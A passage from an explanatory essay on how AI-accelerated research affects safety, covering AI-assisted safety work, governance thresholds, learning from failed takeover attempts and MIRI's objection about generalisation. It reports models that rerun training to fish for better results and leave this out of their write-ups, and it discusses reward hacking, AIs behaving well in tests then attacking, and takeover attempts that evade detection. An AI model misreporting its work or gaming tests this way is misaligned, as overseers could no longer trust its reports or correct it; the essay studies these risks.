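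These results are compatible with METR's. People can choose the ideas while AI does most of the testing, which could double the pace even if AI invents little. METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, and the judgment needed for a long campaign against intelligent opponents could be improving more slowly. But one failed test isn't very reassuring, since Owen and Bye expect that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

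### Safety research with AI help

If AI makes researchers ten times as productive, they could in principle do ten years of safety research in one year. That depends on how well AI does safety research in particular, and the early signs are mixed.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's latest tests. In one, models had to design new ways to evaluate AI. METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing good tests is a large part of safety research, while much of the work that makes AI more capable produces results a computer can score. AI may therefore speed up that dangerous work more than it speeds up safety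 research.

Research done by AI also needs checking. In Epoch AI's experiment, Fable 5 and Sol both repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model) but barely mentioned them in its write-up, and Sol left its own reruns out altogether. Inflated claims about a training method waste researchers' time, but inflated claims that the next AI is safe could do much more harm, and a misaligned AI would have a reason to make them.

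AI can still write code for experiments, look for software flaws and search millions of records, as Claude did after Anthropic's break-ins. People can check a repaired flaw far more easily than an argument that a new AI has good goals, so security work may benefit first.

### Agreements before the gap opens

Lawmaking and treaty negotiation won't speed up much just because research does. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate this by imagining the last century's events happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. They also imagine technology advancing at its usual pace over the century while people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

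A modern example is the US approval of the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine. A key advisory meeting took place almost a month after the final trial results came out, possibly because the regulator has to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. In the fastest cases in the table, a month is more than a tenth of the whole intermediate period.

MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want people to make some decisions before the acceleration, instead of leaving them to later AI advisers. Agreements to share power may be possible only while nobody knows who will end up with it. Spreading data centers and the chip supply chain across several democratic countries would also be hard to arrange after one country had a decisive lead. People also have more leverage over AI while it still needs them, so early agreements with it may be the only ones that last, if anyone can solve the commitment problem.

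Other measures can wait until there are signs that they are needed. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, recommend that governments decide in advance what would make them reconsider their plans. Their examples include AI that by itself completes software projects lasting several weeks, or that substantially automates more than half of AI research. They think the most relevant early sign of rapid gains is how much AI speeds up AI research, and that yearly assessments could be too infrequent.

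Anthropic already has a threshold of this kind, and it shows how hard it can be to tell whether one has been crossed. The company's policy sets it at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to the work, provided that AI plausibly caused the increase. In early November, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already had. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that models from July may have crossed an early warning threshold, although METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. A threshold is much less useful if people need months of confidential data to find out whether an AI has crossed it.

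### Learning from failed attempts

A moderately superhuman AI might attempt a takeover and lose. If people survived with their institutions intact, the attempt would give them far better evidence than any laboratory test could. They could examine the AI's records, find out how it avoided detection and look for the same motives in other models. Governments that had ignored warnings would probably start taking them seriously.

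But early attacks would mostly come from AIs that expected people to shut them down soon, while those that expected their odds of success to improve would wait. Developers who trained each new model to avoid the last one's mistakes might remove only the impatient AIs. A failed attack could also kill millions of people if the AI had a major strategic advantage, so nobody should plan on learning from failed attacks.

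Developers can learn from smaller failures without risking a catastrophe, but only if they detect the failures and have time to change the next model. After Claude Mythos 5's break-in, for example, Anthropic built a simulation of the incident and found that later models behaved better in it.

### Do the lessons carry over?

MIRI's main objection is that success with weak systems may not carry over to strong ones. It argues that many of the problems that matter for superintelligence don't appear in systems too weak to be dangerous, so people would have to solve them on the first attempt that mattered. MIRI compares this to choosing someone for a position of great power by watching them play a board game, when they know that you are watching and that the power isn't real.

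Gradual progress doesn't remove this difficulty. However slowly an AI improves, at some point it first becomes able to attack successfully, and nobody has seen how it behaves in that position. An AI that can tell a real opportunity from a test might behave well in every test and then attack.

Critics accept that no test can remove the risk, but they don't think this makes failure likely. A car that works in one country usually works in another, although nobody has tested it on every road. The risk depends on which differences between test conditions and real ones affect the result. An AI might become willing to take over long before it is able to, as individual people sometimes plot against their governments with no chance of success, and researchers could then study the problem in weak systems. If it instead became able long before it was willing, people would have very capable AIs to help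 them. The worst case is that both happen at about the same time, which is more likely if progress is fast.

One defender of MIRI's argument imagines 24 differences between the AIs that people can safely study and those that could kill them. In this scenario, researchers see early signs of 12 differences, anticipate 6 more, and are surprised by the other 6. A third of the researchers' solutions fail, and everyone dies. A critic replies that it should be enough if two-thirds of the solutions work.

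They are picturing different kinds of solution. Suppose there are six safeguards, each with an independent two-thirds chance of working on a stronger AI. If each deals with a different fatal problem, all six have to work, and the chance of that is (2/3)⁶, or about 9%. If all six are ways to catch the same attack, at least one has to work, and the chance of that is 1 − (1/3)⁶, or about 99.9%. Giving an AI the right goals is more like the first case, while monitoring is more like the second, as long as the monitors don't share a weakness. A moderately superhuman AI can still be stopped after an alarm, so we can rely more on monitoring during the intermediate period than we could later.

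Reward hacking is a useful test of whether developers learn from failure. Defenders of MIRI point out that models still cheat despite current methods, and that companies have kept building stronger models anyway. One critic thinks that if developers first found methods that worked well and then increased AI's abilities slowly, those methods would probably still work after another tenfold increase in effective compute. That is a reasonable guess, but developers haven't been that patient so far.

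Faster progress also leaves very little time between checks. At the old pace of about 40-fold growth a year, effective compute grows tenfold in seven or eight months. At twice that pace, it would take less than four months, and METR needed almost three months just for its assessment of Anthropic.
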